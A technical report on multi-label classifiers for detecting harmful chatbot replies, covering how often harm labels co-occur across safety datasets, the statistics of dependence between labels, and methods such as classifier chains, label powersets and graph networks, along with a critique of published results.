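The journal version adds BERT-conf, which is designed to correct BERT's least certain predictions. It first estimates how reliable each prediction is. The simplest estimate is the highest probability in BERT's softmax output. But a classifier can give a high probability to a wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the probability that BERT gives to the true category.

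BERT-conf then changes a percentage of the predictions, starting with the least confident. The team chose that percentage on the validation set. With two classes, BERT-conf flips malevolent to non-malevolent and vice versa. With 11 or 18 classes, it only changes harm categories to non-malevolent, so it cannot correct "anger" to "blame".

Macro F1 rises by only about half a point in each case, to 80.82% with two classes, 60.94% with 11 and 56.08% with 18, and the journal version marks only the last gain as statistically significant. With 18 classes, precision improves from 59.31% to 62.82% while recall drops from 53.22% to 51.68%. One would expect this from a method that can only remove harm labels, but the tradeoff is questionable for a safety filter because lower recall lets more malevolent replies through.

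In the two-class version, if confidence is simply the largest share, an utterance with a 0.49 share for malevolence can be flagged while one with a 0.51 share passes. An ordinary threshold would never flag the lower share and pass the higher one.

### Training on reworded utterances

The workers also had to reword at least one malevolent utterance in each dialogue without changing its category. For instance, one Twitter user wrote "I'm boutta drive home drunk" and joked about dying on the way, and a worker reworded this as "I'm going to drive home although I'm drunk." The team kept a rewording only if its label matched the final label of the original.

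Training on these rewordings could teach a detector to recognize the same harm in different words. The table gives BERT's macro F1 scores from the journal version. The preprint has the same scores except for one, which is 63.28 instead of 63.00.

| Training data | Test data | 2 classes | 11 classes | 18 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utterances | Original | 80.37 | 60.37 | 55.57 |
| Originals and rewordings | Original | 81.38 | 60.16 | 56.60 |
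| Originals and rewordings | Originals and rewordings | 83.90 | 63.00 | 59.03 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the scores are about 3 points higher than in the first. But those two rows use different tests, and the rewordings may be easier to classify, as the drunk-driving example suggests. Comparing the first two rows is fairer because they use the same test. The gain there is about 1 point with two or 18 classes, and the score drops slightly with 11. Reading the preceding utterances helped more, adding 2.4 points with 18 classes.

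Even the 1-point gain may come from the larger share of malevolent examples in the training data, though Zhang and colleagues credit the greater variety of wording. All but five of the rewordings are malevolent, so adding them raises the malevolent share of the data from about 26% to 33%. A classifier trained on a larger share of malevolent examples tends to flag more utterances, which raises recall and lowers precision. With 18 classes, recall did rise, from 53.22% to 57.66%, and precision fell from 59.31% to 56.26%. Training on exact copies of the malevolent utterances would have tested whether the wording mattered, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

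### The jealousy comparison

Jealousy is a group of its own, so it covers the same utterances whether the taxonomy has 11 classes or 18. But BERT's F1 for jealousy was 72.73% with 11 classes and 80.00% with 18. The only difference was how finely the taxonomy divided the other categories, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that the categories influence one another. The result made them suspect that detectors should take relations between categories into account.

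The evidence for this is very weak. Recall was 80% with both 11 and 18 classes, while precision rose from 66.67% to 80%. These percentages could come from a test set with just five jealous utterances. BERT would have found four of them both times, with two false alarms among 11 classes and one among 18. Multiples of five would also fit, but the whole difference could be one false alarm.

Both versions report that the difference is statistically significant under a paired t-test. If the test compared predictions utterance by utterance, one changed prediction would give a p-value of about 0.32, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Reaching significance would require about four fewer false alarms, which would imply about 20 jealous utterances in the test set. Even a real difference would not show that a detector benefits from learning which harms occur together. Softmax makes categories compete,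 so dividing the rival categories differently can change which category scores highest without any such learning.

### What one label cannot express

A stronger reason to move beyond single labels is that many utterances fit more than one. In *Improving Multi-label Malevolence Detection in Dialogues through Multi-faceted Label Correlation Enhancement*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) give the example of an utterance that calls a group of people disgusting. It expresses both disgust and a negative intergroup attitude, but a worker labelling the original dataset could record only one of them.

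Softmax also makes an utterance with two clear harms look like an uncertain case. If BERT scores disgust and negative intergroup attitude equally high, neither can have a share above 0.5. An ambiguous utterance that expresses only one of them could produce the same shares. BERT-conf uses the largest share as its measure of confidence, so it might relabel the doubly harmful utterance as non-malevolent.

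Such utterances are common in this dataset. When workers relabeled the validation and test sets and could choose several labels per utterance, they gave more than one label to 45% of the malevolent utterances.

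## Why do several harm labels so often apply to the same reply?

The relabelled validation and test sets form a dataset called MDMD, short for multi-label dialogue malevolence detection. Zhang and colleagues had three workers label its 8,462 utterances, and the workers' agreement had a kappa of 0.701. They marked 2,098 utterances as malevolent.

| Labels on a malevolent utterance | Utterances | Share |
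|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,146 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 838 | 39.9% |
| 3 | 107 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 7 | 0.3% |

Of the 8,462 utterances, 952 have two to four labels. Scattering the same 3,171 labels at random would put two or more on only about 450 utterances. Some of this clustering occurs because three quarters of the utterances are harmless and have no harm label.

These counts don't show which categories occur together. Zhang and colleagues give a "correlation value" of 0.1923 for violence and self-hurt, but it measures how similar the two labels are inside the model and in the wording of their utterances, not how often they occur together.

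### How to measure a link between two labels

The correlation between two labels is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as chance would give, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. Its maximum is 1 and its minimum is −1. For N replies, of which a have one label, b have the other and c have both, the formula is:

correlation = (N × c − a × b) / √(a × (N − a) × b × (N − b))

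Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are insults, 80 are discriminatory and 40 are both. If the labels were independent, about 8 replies would have both. A reply picked at random has an 8% chance of being discriminatory, but an insult has a 40% chance. The correlation between the two labels is 0.39.

Two labels can be modestly correlated even when one never appears without the other. If 200 of the 1,000 replies were insults and 20 were threats, and every threat was also an insult, the correlation would be only 0.29, because most insults would not be threats.

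### Published correlations

Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between discrimination and hate speech in BeaverTails, and one of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime in PKU-SafeRLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they also found links between insulting and discriminatory behaviour and between privacy violation and cybercrime, but most other pairs had low or negative correlations.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, a set of 1,341 texts in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole) with translations into three other languages. The texts are forum posts and prompts, not chatbot replies. In this set, the labels for physical violence and the more severe of two levels of hate overlap most. Misconduct overlaps moderately with insults, explicit sexual content and physical violence, while the other categories are largely independent.

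In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) studied 2,849 answers that one language model gave to medical questions from three test sets. Five language models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, and the median became the final score for each kind. The table includes the strongest correlations highlighted in the paper and one weak one for comparison.

| Dataset | Pair | Correlation |
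|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 0.408 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Economic crime and white-collar crime | 0.55 |
| No-Harm-Jury | Harm to the patient's autonomy and economic harm | 0.54, 0.53, 0.68 |
| No-Harm-Jury | Informational harm (such as false facts) and epistemic harm (such as pseudoscience) | 0.59, 0.63, 0.58 |
| No-Harm-Jury | Psychological harm and economic harm | 0.62 on one test set |
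| No-Harm-Jury | Social harm (such as stereotyping) and privacy harm | 0.10, 0.35, 0.39 |

The medical correlations are between scores, which can rise and fall together even when no label applies. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa flag an answer if any of its final scores reaches 0.4. On the test set about research abstracts, no answer scored above 0.35 for harm to autonomy, so none would receive that label. The correlation of 0.54 between autonomy and economic harm on this set therefore describes differences among answers that a detector would mostly not flag.

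### Leaving out harmless replies can reverse the result

In the invented example, 140 of the 1,000 replies are harmful: 60 are only insulting, 40 are only discriminatory and 40 are both. The correlation between the two labels is 0.39 over all 1,000 replies but −0.55 over the 140 harmful ones, even though no label has changed.

The sign flips because only replies with at least one of the two labels were included, which statisticians call a selection effect. Any harmful reply that isn't an insult must therefore be discriminatory. All 40 replies that aren't insults are discriminatory, compared with still 40% of the 100 that are, so insults are now less likely than other replies to be discriminatory.

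More categories would weaken this effect, because some harmful replies would then have neither of these two labels. If another 60 of the 1,000 replies were harmful in other ways, the correlation over all 200 harmful replies would be exactly 0. With 260 of these other harmful replies, it would be 0.29. Adding harmless replies also raises the correlation, though not by much in this example. With 10,000 replies in total and the same insults and discriminatory replies, it would be 0.44.

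Both calculations are correct. The correlation over all replies is relevant to a detector that screens everything a chatbot writes, and the correlation over harmful replies is relevant to a second detector that only sorts replies already flagged as harmful.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa included every non-empty answer, harmless or not. For the other three datasets, it is unclear from the descriptions of the correlation or co-occurrence charts whether safe items are included. This could matter a good deal, since about 45% of the pairs in BeaverTails and 23% of the texts in RabakBench are safe. The selection effect should be milder in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF than in the two-label example because they have more categories (14 and 19).

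Leaving out safe pairs could explain some of the negative correlations in PKU-SafeRLHF, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that their categories separate different harms well. Two categories that each apply to 10% of all pairs and never occur together have a correlation of −0.11. If half the pairs are safe and the calculation leaves them out, each category applies to 20% of the remaining pairs and the correlation becomes −0.25.

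### Overlapping definitions

Some labels occur together because their definitions overlap. In PKU-SafeRLHF, economic crime means illegal acts for economic or professional benefit, and white-collar crime means abusing professional power for personal gain. Embezzlement fits both, so it makes sense that this pair has the highest correlation Ji and colleagues report.

In BeaverTails, the labels for violence and "non-violent unethical behaviour" are correlated despite their names. Ji and colleagues explain that their violence category includes incitement and detailed help with crimes, neither of which has to involve physical force. Chua and colleagues attribute the overlap between severe hate and physical violence in RabakBench to the definition of severe hate, which includes calls for violence against a protected group.

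Definitions can also prevent two labels from applying to the same reply. The labelling instructions for RabakBench reserve "hateful" for attacks on protected traits, such as race or religion, and "insults" for attacks on anything else, such as looks or intelligence. A sneer at someone's race is therefore labelled "hateful" but not "insults". The milder level of hate, which covers such remarks, is one of the two most independent categories in the dataset. The two levels of hate can never occur together, because annotators must choose only the more severe one.

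The evidence that overlapping definitions make labels co-occur is fairly strong, since the overlap is visible in the definitions themselves. It is less clear how much of each correlation this explains. To find out, a team would have to label the same replies twice, once with overlapping definitions and once with separate ones. Comparing BeaverTails with RabakBench would not answer the question, because their texts differ as well as their definitions.

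### One reply that does several harmful things

Labels with separate definitions can also apply to the same act. In one example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and the model recommends emails that trick staff into installing malicious software. The annotators labelled the answer as both cybercrime and endangering national security. Either harm can occur alone, as when a hacker breaks into a shop's computers or an official leaks secrets in conversation.

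MDMD has a similar case in which someone says that having their head smashed into a brick building would hurt less. The correct labels are violence and self-hurt, because the speaker describes a violent act and is also its victim.

The same explanation may apply to the medical answers. An answer that recommends an unnecessary scan as the only option costs the patient money and hides the alternatives. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa list unnecessary investigations under economic harm and restricting a patient's options under harm to autonomy, so both scores should rise.

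These examples show that the cause exists, but not how common it is. To estimate that, annotators could mark the words that justify each label. If they marked different words for each label, that would suggest the reply contains separate acts, as in the timetable example, where "I'm sick of this" is angry and "you never listen" is blaming. If they marked the same words for both, a reviewer would still have to decide whether one act causes two harms or the definitions overlap.

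### Harms that provoke one another

One harmful message may lead to another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a speaker who blames someone is likely to do so again, and that the other person is likely to respond with anger. This pattern links labels on different messages, but it could also lead to several labels on one message. Someone who is told "It's your fault" may reply angrily and blame the accuser in the same message.

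The evidence for this is thin. Zhang and colleagues give an example and train a model to learn such patterns, but their training data have only one label per utterance. They don't report how often anger and blame occur together after a blaming message compared with a neutral one. MDMD contains whole dialogues with several labels per utterance, so a researcher could use it to make that comparison. Even then, the result would describe people on Twitter, and a chatbot trained to stay polite may not respond to blame the same way.

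Provocation over several turns cannot explain the correlations in BeaverTails. Most of its questions come from longer conversations between testers and a chatbot, but Ji and colleagues kept only the first question of each. The medical answers also respond to single questions.

### The choice of prompts

A dataset's prompts partly determine which harms can appear together in one reply. Most prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF target a single harm category. A reply to a prompt about cybercrime is unlikely to mention animal abuse, so single-category prompts probably lower the correlations between unrelated categories.

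The way prompts are written can also make some labels appear together more often. One sample prompt is about how to launder money from drug trafficking, which invites an answer about both drugs and economic crime. Ji and colleagues also had a model add background to the prompts. To a question about discharging industrial waste into rivers, it added a complaint about the cost of treating the waste, which gives the environmental damage a financial motive.

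Repeated prompts can strengthen the link between two labels. BeaverTails has 333,963 annotated prompt-reply pairs but only 16,851 unique prompts, or about 20 pairs per prompt. A single prompt that invites two harms can therefore add many pairs with both labels.

Prompts written to cover particular harms are still common. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), trained annotators wrote prompts to cover four harm categories at four severity levels. The paper warns that the resulting 1,250 pairs do not show how common harm is in natural traffic. The same caution applies to how often harms occur together. None of these datasets comes with a comparison between the correlations from its chosen prompts and those from a random sample of real requests to the same chatbot, so it remains unknown how much the choice of prompts affects the correlations.

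### Annotators who are unsure

Annotators may also tick several related boxes because they can't decide between them. The bribery answer in PKU-SafeRLHF may be an example. Its labels are economic crime, white-collar crime and privacy violation, although it reveals nobody's personal information. The annotator may have chosen the privacy label because the answer gives advice about encrypted payments and a non-disclosure agreement, but the published example doesn't include a reason.

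If unsure annotators tick extra boxes, we would expect them to apply more labels when all the boxes are on one screen. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested different layouts in *Annotation Sensitivity*, using 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five ways of labelling offensive language and hate speech.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
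|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of each kind, which doesn't fit the guess about ticking extra boxes. However, these rates are for each label separately, so the share of tweets with both labels could still be highest on the single screen. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels, at 40.0% compared with 35.4% and 33.8% on separate screens.

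The layout also affects the labels that language models give, and these models now do much of this labelling. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models. Asking for both labels in one request, with offensive language first, raised the rate of offensive-language labels by 2.7 percentage points and of hate-speech labels by 2.3. Kern and colleagues found the opposite with people, though again the rates are for each label separately.

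A related possibility is the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences several separate judgements. An annotator who finds a reply nasty might see insult, threat and prejudice in it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures this effect in essay grading by correlating a grader's scores for different traits after adjusting for essay quality. On one set of essays, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47 for two human graders, with a median of 0.19 for the language models. On another, they were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans, with a median of 0.37 for the models. Essay grading is only an analogy for harm labelling, but these results suggest that the halo effect can be substantial even among human graders.

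A model that checks for several harms in one request may carelessly mark related labels together. Judging each criterion separately is a common precaution against this, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts it for that reason. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also used a separate request for each kind of harm, so careless marking is unlikely to explain their correlations. A halo effect is still possible, because each model read the whole answer every time and the same poor overall impression could have influenced every label.

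In PKU-SafeRLHF, the annotation process could have raised or lowered the number of labels. Annotators saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which was instructed to list every relevant category, and they may have accepted some that they would not have chosen themselves. But the annotators' guidelines allowed them to drop the milder categories when a pair's harms differed greatly in severity. In one example, the guidelines keep only violence and physical harm for a pair that also involves psychological harm and economic crime.

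The labeling process also matters for MDMD. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the three workers' choices. If they kept every label that any worker chose, an utterance that one worker called angry and another called disgusted would get two labels, even if each worker saw only one harm. In addition, 41% of malevolent utterances in the validation set have several labels, compared with 48% in the test set. Random samples of this size would rarely differ by so much, so differences between workers or batches may partly explain the gap.

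BeaverTails could provide a more direct test. Ji and colleagues asked its annotators to rate their confidence from 0 to 3, so a researcher could check whether the least confident annotators ticked more boxes for the same question and answer.

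## When does it help a classifier to know that labels are related?

In the invented set of 1,000 replies, 40% of insults were discriminatory, compared with 8% of all replies. A detector that finds an insult can use this link to raise its score for discrimination, but the link adds nothing if the text already makes clear whether the reply is discriminatory.

In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) complain that researchers often credit improvements to label relations without checking the cause. They distinguish two kinds of dependence between labels and work out which measures of accuracy can benefit from each.

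### Marginal and conditional dependence

Two labels are marginally dependent if they are related across a whole dataset, which is what the correlations in the last section measure. They are conditionally dependent if they are still related once the reply is known. The definitions of independence differ only in the condition:

marginal independence: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

conditional independence: P(A and B | reply) = P(A | reply) × P(B | reply)

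Labels can be conditionally dependent only when the text of the reply leaves some doubt about them. In the earlier example of "Well, that was clever", learning that the reply isn't angry would also rule out blame. A plain threat leaves less doubt, so learning one label gives much less information about the others. *MLCBART* (2026), which presents a statistical model of label correlations, reports that these correlations matter less when the input strongly predicts the labels.

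Either kind of dependence can exist without the other. Dembczyński and colleagues give an example in which two labels agree on half of the items and disagree on the other half. The labels' overall correlation is zero, yet anyone who knows which half an item belongs to can work out one label from the other.

Marginal dependence is mainly useful when training examples are scarce. If similar wording signals both blame and arrogance, examples of blame can help a classifier learn arrogance. Dembczyński and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 training items. They used stacking, in which a second round of classifiers corrects each label's score using the first-round scores for all labels. Stacking helped most when every label followed the same underlying rule, and it did worse than independent classifiers when the labels had nothing in common.

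### Why the best answer depends on the measure

The best answers for Hamming loss and exact match can differ, as they did for "Well, that was clever". To see why, suppose a reply has a 0.40 chance of no harm, a 0.25 chance of blame alone, and a 0.35 chance of blame and anger together. Anger never occurs alone. The table shows how each possible answer would score on average.

| Answer | Chance of an exact match | Expected Hamming loss |
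|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| Blame | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Anger | 0 | 0.625 |
| Blame and anger | 0.35 | 0.525 |

The best answer for Hamming loss is blame alone. Hamming loss adds up the errors on each label, so a detector can minimise it by deciding each label separately. Blame has a total probability of 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60, above one half, and anger has a probability of 0.35, below one half.

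For exact match, the best answer is the most probable complete set, which here is "no harm". The separate probabilities of 0.60 for blame and 0.35 for anger are not enough to find it. If the two labels kept these probabilities but were conditionally independent, the chance of blame alone would be 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, and the chance of no harm only 0.26. Blame would then be the best answer on both measures. The best answer for exact match therefore depends on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of labels.

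Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the best answer for exact match is also the best for Hamming loss if the labels are conditionally independent, or if one complete set of labels has a probability of at least one half. Otherwise, with 17 labels, the best answer for exact match can have an expected Hamming loss almost 0.79 higher than the best possible. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, 2022) treats the two measures as extreme cases of a broader family, so developers can also choose a measure in between.

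Macro F1, like Hamming loss, scores each label separately. In principle, a classifier can do well on it with only good probabilities for the individual labels and suitable thresholds. *Learning label-label correlations in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2024) points out that measures of this kind cannot detect whether a classifier models conditional dependence.

### What a safety filter needs to know

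The reply in the example has a 60% chance of being harmful, but a detector built for exact match would label it harmless because that 60% is split between two sets of labels, each less likely than "no harm".

Deciding each label separately can fail in the same way. Suppose another reply has a 0.35 chance of blame alone, a 0.35 chance of anger alone and a 0.30 chance of no harm. Neither label's probability reaches 0.5, so the detector assigns neither, although the chance of some harm is 0.70.

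A filter that blocks replies should instead estimate the probability that a reply contains at least one harm, and set its threshold by how bad each kind of error is. If letting a harmful reply through is three times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any reply whose chance of harm is above 25%, and both replies are far above that.

The individual label scores don't determine the probability that a reply contains some harm. With 0.60 for blame and 0.35 for anger, it could be anything from 0.60 to 0.95, and assuming independence would give 0.74. A common shortcut is to use the highest label score, as *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) does with its 14 harm categories. This is exact for the first reply, because anger never occurs there without blame, but it gives 0.35 instead of 0.70 for the second. A separate output trained to predict whether a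 reply contains any harm avoids the problem without modeling how the labels are related.

### One classifier per label

The simplest method, binary relevance, trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, so 17 harm categories would require 17 classifiers. Each classifier treats replies with its label as positive examples and all others as negative. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025), which covers hate speech, lists two drawbacks: the method ignores correlations between labels, and it requires a lot of computation.

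A simpler way to use label relations is the multi-label detector described at the start of the report, which has one encoder and a sigmoid output for each label. Although the outputs are separate, every label's training examples shape the same encoder, so the detector can learn marginal dependence without any special design. A new method has to outperform this detector to show that modeling label relations explicitly is worthwhile.

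A model that decides each label independently can still learn which labels tend to occur together. *Multi-Label Classification for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2024) describes such a model, which labels how sentences relate to each other. It produced pairs of labels in much the same proportions as the data, and learned, for example, that "purpose" and "manner" often go together. But it couldn't distinguish cases with both labels from cases with only one, so reproducing a correlation doesn't guarantee accuracy on individual texts.

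### Classifier chains

A chain decides the labels in order and gives each classifier the earlier labels as extra input. It follows the product rule of probability:

P(all labels | reply) = P(label 1 | reply) × P(label 2 | reply, label 1) × …

Each classifier in the chain is trained with the correct earlier labels as input, but in use it receives the chain's own predictions, so an early mistake can cause later ones. The usual chain also picks the likelier option at each step, so the result can depend on the order of the labels.

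In the first example, the chain's output depends on which label it decides first, even though all its probabilities are correct. If it starts with blame, it predicts blame (0.60). The chance of anger given blame is 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58, so it predicts anger too. Outputting both labels is not the best answer for either Hamming loss or exact match. If it starts with anger, it predicts no anger (0.35). The chance of blame given no anger is 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38, so it predicts no blame either and outputs "no harm".

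Checking every combination of labels would fix this, but each added label doubles their number. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) describes remedies that need less computation, such as combining many chains with random orders or choosing one order based on how uncertain each label is given the others. It also proposes fitting the whole chain at once instead of one classifier at a time.

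A language model that writes out a list of labels works much like a chain, since each label it writes becomes input for the next. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 models put nearly all the probability on one label at a time. On one set of tweets labelled for emotion, in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, the label ranked second at the first step was not the one written next. A developer therefore can't use the probabilities at the first step as scores for all the labels.

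### Treating each set of labels as a class

The label powerset method treats every combination of labels as a separate class. With the labels "blame" and "anger", for example, an ordinary softmax classifier chooses among "blame", "anger", "blame and anger" and "no harm". The method models the joint distribution directly, so it suits exact match. It also gives the probability that a reply contains any harm, which is 1 minus the probability of "no harm".

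A powerset classifier treats each combination of labels as a separate class, which is difficult because seventeen labels have 131,072 possible combinations. Of these, 2,380 contain exactly four labels, but only seven utterances in MDMD have four labels. Most implementations can't predict a combination that is missing from the training data. RAKEL is a compromise that trains several powerset classifiers, each on a small random group of labels, and combines their votes.

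Dembczyński and colleagues compared powerset with binary relevance on song clips labelled with six moods. Powerset predicted the full set of labels correctly for 34.7% of clips, compared with 22.3% for binary relevance, but its Hamming loss was slightly worse (0.213 against 0.207). In their artificial data with many independent errors, powerset performed much worse as the number of labels grew.

Their test on photographs shows how a weak baseline can make it look as if label relations help. When both methods used linear classifiers, powerset had a Hamming loss of 0.094 and binary relevance had 0.101. With more flexible classifiers, binary relevance reduced its loss to 0.091. Powerset may have won the first comparison because combining many linear classifiers let it draw more complex boundaries.

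### Label embeddings and graphs

Neural detectors can also represent each label as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and relate the embeddings to one another. There are several ways to do this:

- *Modeling Label Semantics for Predicting Emotional Reactions* (2020) learns a matrix of label relations and uses it to recalculate each label's raw score as a weighted sum of the others.
- *Leveraging Label Correlations in a Multi-label Setting* (2022) adds a training penalty of (similarity of two label representations − their known correlation)², averaged over all pairs of labels.
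- *SpanEmo* (2021) penalises a model for scoring wrong labels above right ones. For each pair of a wrong and a right label, the penalty grows with exp(wrong score − right score).

The last penalty is called "label-correlation aware", but a model can reduce it without learning which labels go together. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that sorting labels by their individual probabilities is enough to minimise the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs.

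A graph network starts from counts of how often labels occur together. Kou and colleagues build one for toxic text in four steps:

1. For each pair of labels, they calculate the share of validation texts that have both. This gives a matrix A.
2. They divide each entry by the square root of the product of its two labels' row totals, so that common labels don't dominate. Call the result Â.
3. They represent each label's name by a standard word embedding and stack these in a matrix E. Two layers then mix related labels: H = ReLU(Â E W₀) and W = Â H W₁. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W₀ and W₁.
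4. Each row of W is now the set of weights for one label. The detector multiplies these weights by the numbers that represent the text and applies a sigmoid.

If anger and blame often occur together, mixing label weights through the graph makes their weights more alike. This may help a label that has few examples of its own, but it can also reproduce coincidences in the dataset. For example, if most training replies about money laundering answer prompts about drug dealers, the graph will link money laundering to drug dealing, and the detector may then wrongly apply the drug label to a reply about a crooked accountant.

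Researchers working on images have tried to limit this problem. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026) describes models that add a second graph calculated from the image itself, and another model that averages the messages between labels to avoid overemphasising co-occurrence. *HyperLabel* (2026) uses a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two labels. Links can also come from written rules instead of counts.

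### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes how the encoder represents texts. It pulls texts with the same labels together and pushes other texts apart. For a reply i and a reply s with matching labels, the loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(i, s) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(i, k) / τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two representations are, k runs over all the other replies in the batch, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates them.

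When replies can have several labels, it is unclear which ones should count as matches in contrastive learning. *An Effective Deployment of Contrastive Learning in Multi-label Text Classification* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with emotions, and it applies equally to harms. If one shared label counts as a match, a reply labelled angry moves towards one labelled angry and blaming, which moves towards one labelled only blaming. The first and last end up close together although they share no label. Matching only replies with identical sets of labels avoids this, but replies with rare sets then have few or no matches.

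Lin and colleagues also propose weighting each pair by the Jaccard score of its two label sets. The weight should go in front of the logarithm. Their printed formula puts it inside, where it only adds a constant and has no effect on what the model learns. For pairs with no shared label, the printed formula would also require the logarithm of zero.

### Tests on harmful text

Kou and colleagues test this most directly, because they add the graph to an otherwise complete detector. They trained on 88,762 texts with one label each, then validated and tested on 15,063 texts with all applicable labels. The scores are mean average precision, which averages each label's precision over all levels of recall.

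| Test data | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts (Q-A-MLL) | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| User prompts (H-X-MLL) | 0.191 | 0.206 |
| Model replies (R-A-MLL) | 0.291 | 0.306 |

The graph helped on all three sets, but only by 0.015 to 0.020. The results table has one number per setting, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs. The graph also adds information, since its counts come from fully labelled texts while the training texts have one label each. Some of the gain may come from these extra labels rather than the graph network.

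A much larger gap in the same paper has little to do with label relations. An ordinary sigmoid detector scored 0.106 on model replies and the full system scored 0.306, but even the most basic version of Kou and colleagues' detector scored 0.280. The ordinary detector scored lower because it treats every unrecorded label as absent.

Incomplete labels are a problem for any method that learns relations between labels from data. In a single-label dataset, no two labels occur together, so a detector that treats every unmarked label as absent learns that anger rules out blame. Kou and colleagues deal with this by estimating the missing labels from similar texts and from how common each label is. MCRF, Zhang and colleagues' model for malevolent dialogue, also has to learn from single-label data.

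Ovalle and colleagues use label relations only to decide which missing labels to treat as evidence that a harm is absent. For each harmful training example, they mark at most one other category as absent, choosing one that rarely occurs with the recorded harm. Training ignores the remaining unrecorded categories, so an example of fraud doesn't teach the detector that the text involves no other illegal activity. The finished detector still scores its 14 categories independently.

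That detector caught 93.2% of harmful replies when any category's score could trigger a flag, and 91.5% when only the score for the recorded category counted. So it mostly finds the right category without explicitly modeling how labels are related. The difference was larger for user requests about illegal activities (76.4% versus 66.4%), a category that overlaps with fraud. These results don't show how much the treatment of missing labels helped, because there was no comparison with a detector trained the usual way.

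The evidence on chains is mixed. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) varied the order in which language models output four labels for toxic comments.

| Model | Default order | Reversed order | Most informative labels first | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.22% | 82.59% | 85.14% | 85.81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.87% | 68.90% | 71.96% | 74.26% |
| GPT-2 | 88.02% | 88.17% | 88.15% | 88.63% |

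Label order matters a good deal for the Qwen model and hardly at all for GPT-2, the oldest and most accurate of the three models. The last column overstates the method's performance if the best order was picked after seeing the results. The experiment shows that a bad order can hurt performance, but it doesn't show that a chain is worth using, because it doesn't include a detector that decides the four labels independently.

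Asking a language model about each label separately removes the order. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard model that works this way, with one yes-or-no question for each safety concern. When Ma and colleagues tried separate questions with Llama 3 70B, the average F1 per text rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on emotions but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral judgements. A fine-tuned BERT did much better than either approach, scoring 0.64 on emotions and 0.82 on moral judgements.

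Comparing results across papers doesn't settle the question either. Bäumler and colleagues reviewed 24 publications on multi-label hate-speech models and found that the models were evaluated inconsistently. *A Fusion of context-aware based BanglaBERT and Two-Layer Stacked LSTM Framework* (2026) cites a powerset classifier for cyberbullying whose accuracy fell from 93% with two labels to 88% with five. This fits the worry about rare combinations, but five labels might be harder than two for any method.

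Some experiments outside harmful text found no clear benefit from modelling label relations. *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026) compared a layer that lets label embeddings interact with a plain output layer. The plain layer had a slightly higher F1 in four of five training runs, although the interaction layer improved the ranking. Only a few frequent pairs of labels in that dataset were related, and the rarest labels were close to independent. In *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports* (2024), separate classifiers for twelve categories outperformed a shared multi-label model. This suggests that sharing an encoder can also reduce accuracy, so separate classifiers are worth including in the comparison when developers have the resources to run them.

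## How did one model learn label relations from single-label data?

Zhang and colleagues' model for the multi-label task is MCRF, short for "multi-faceted label correlation enhanced CRF". Its training utterances have one label each, so it can't learn from them which harms occur together. It gets information about label relations from the taxonomy, the wording of the utterances and the order of labels in a dialogue. They report a macro F1 almost 6 points above the better of two baselines, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when they removed one component.

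### One label in training, several in the test

The 1,397 malevolent utterances in the test set have 2,156 labels, or about 1.5 each. If the training utterances are similar, a malevolent one is missing about half a label on average, and the data don't show which ones are incomplete.

Researchers call this problem single-positive multi-label learning. *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (2022) formally defines it as a setting where each example has a set of true labels but the learner is given only one of them. Treating all the other labels as absent turns every unrecorded true label into a false negative.

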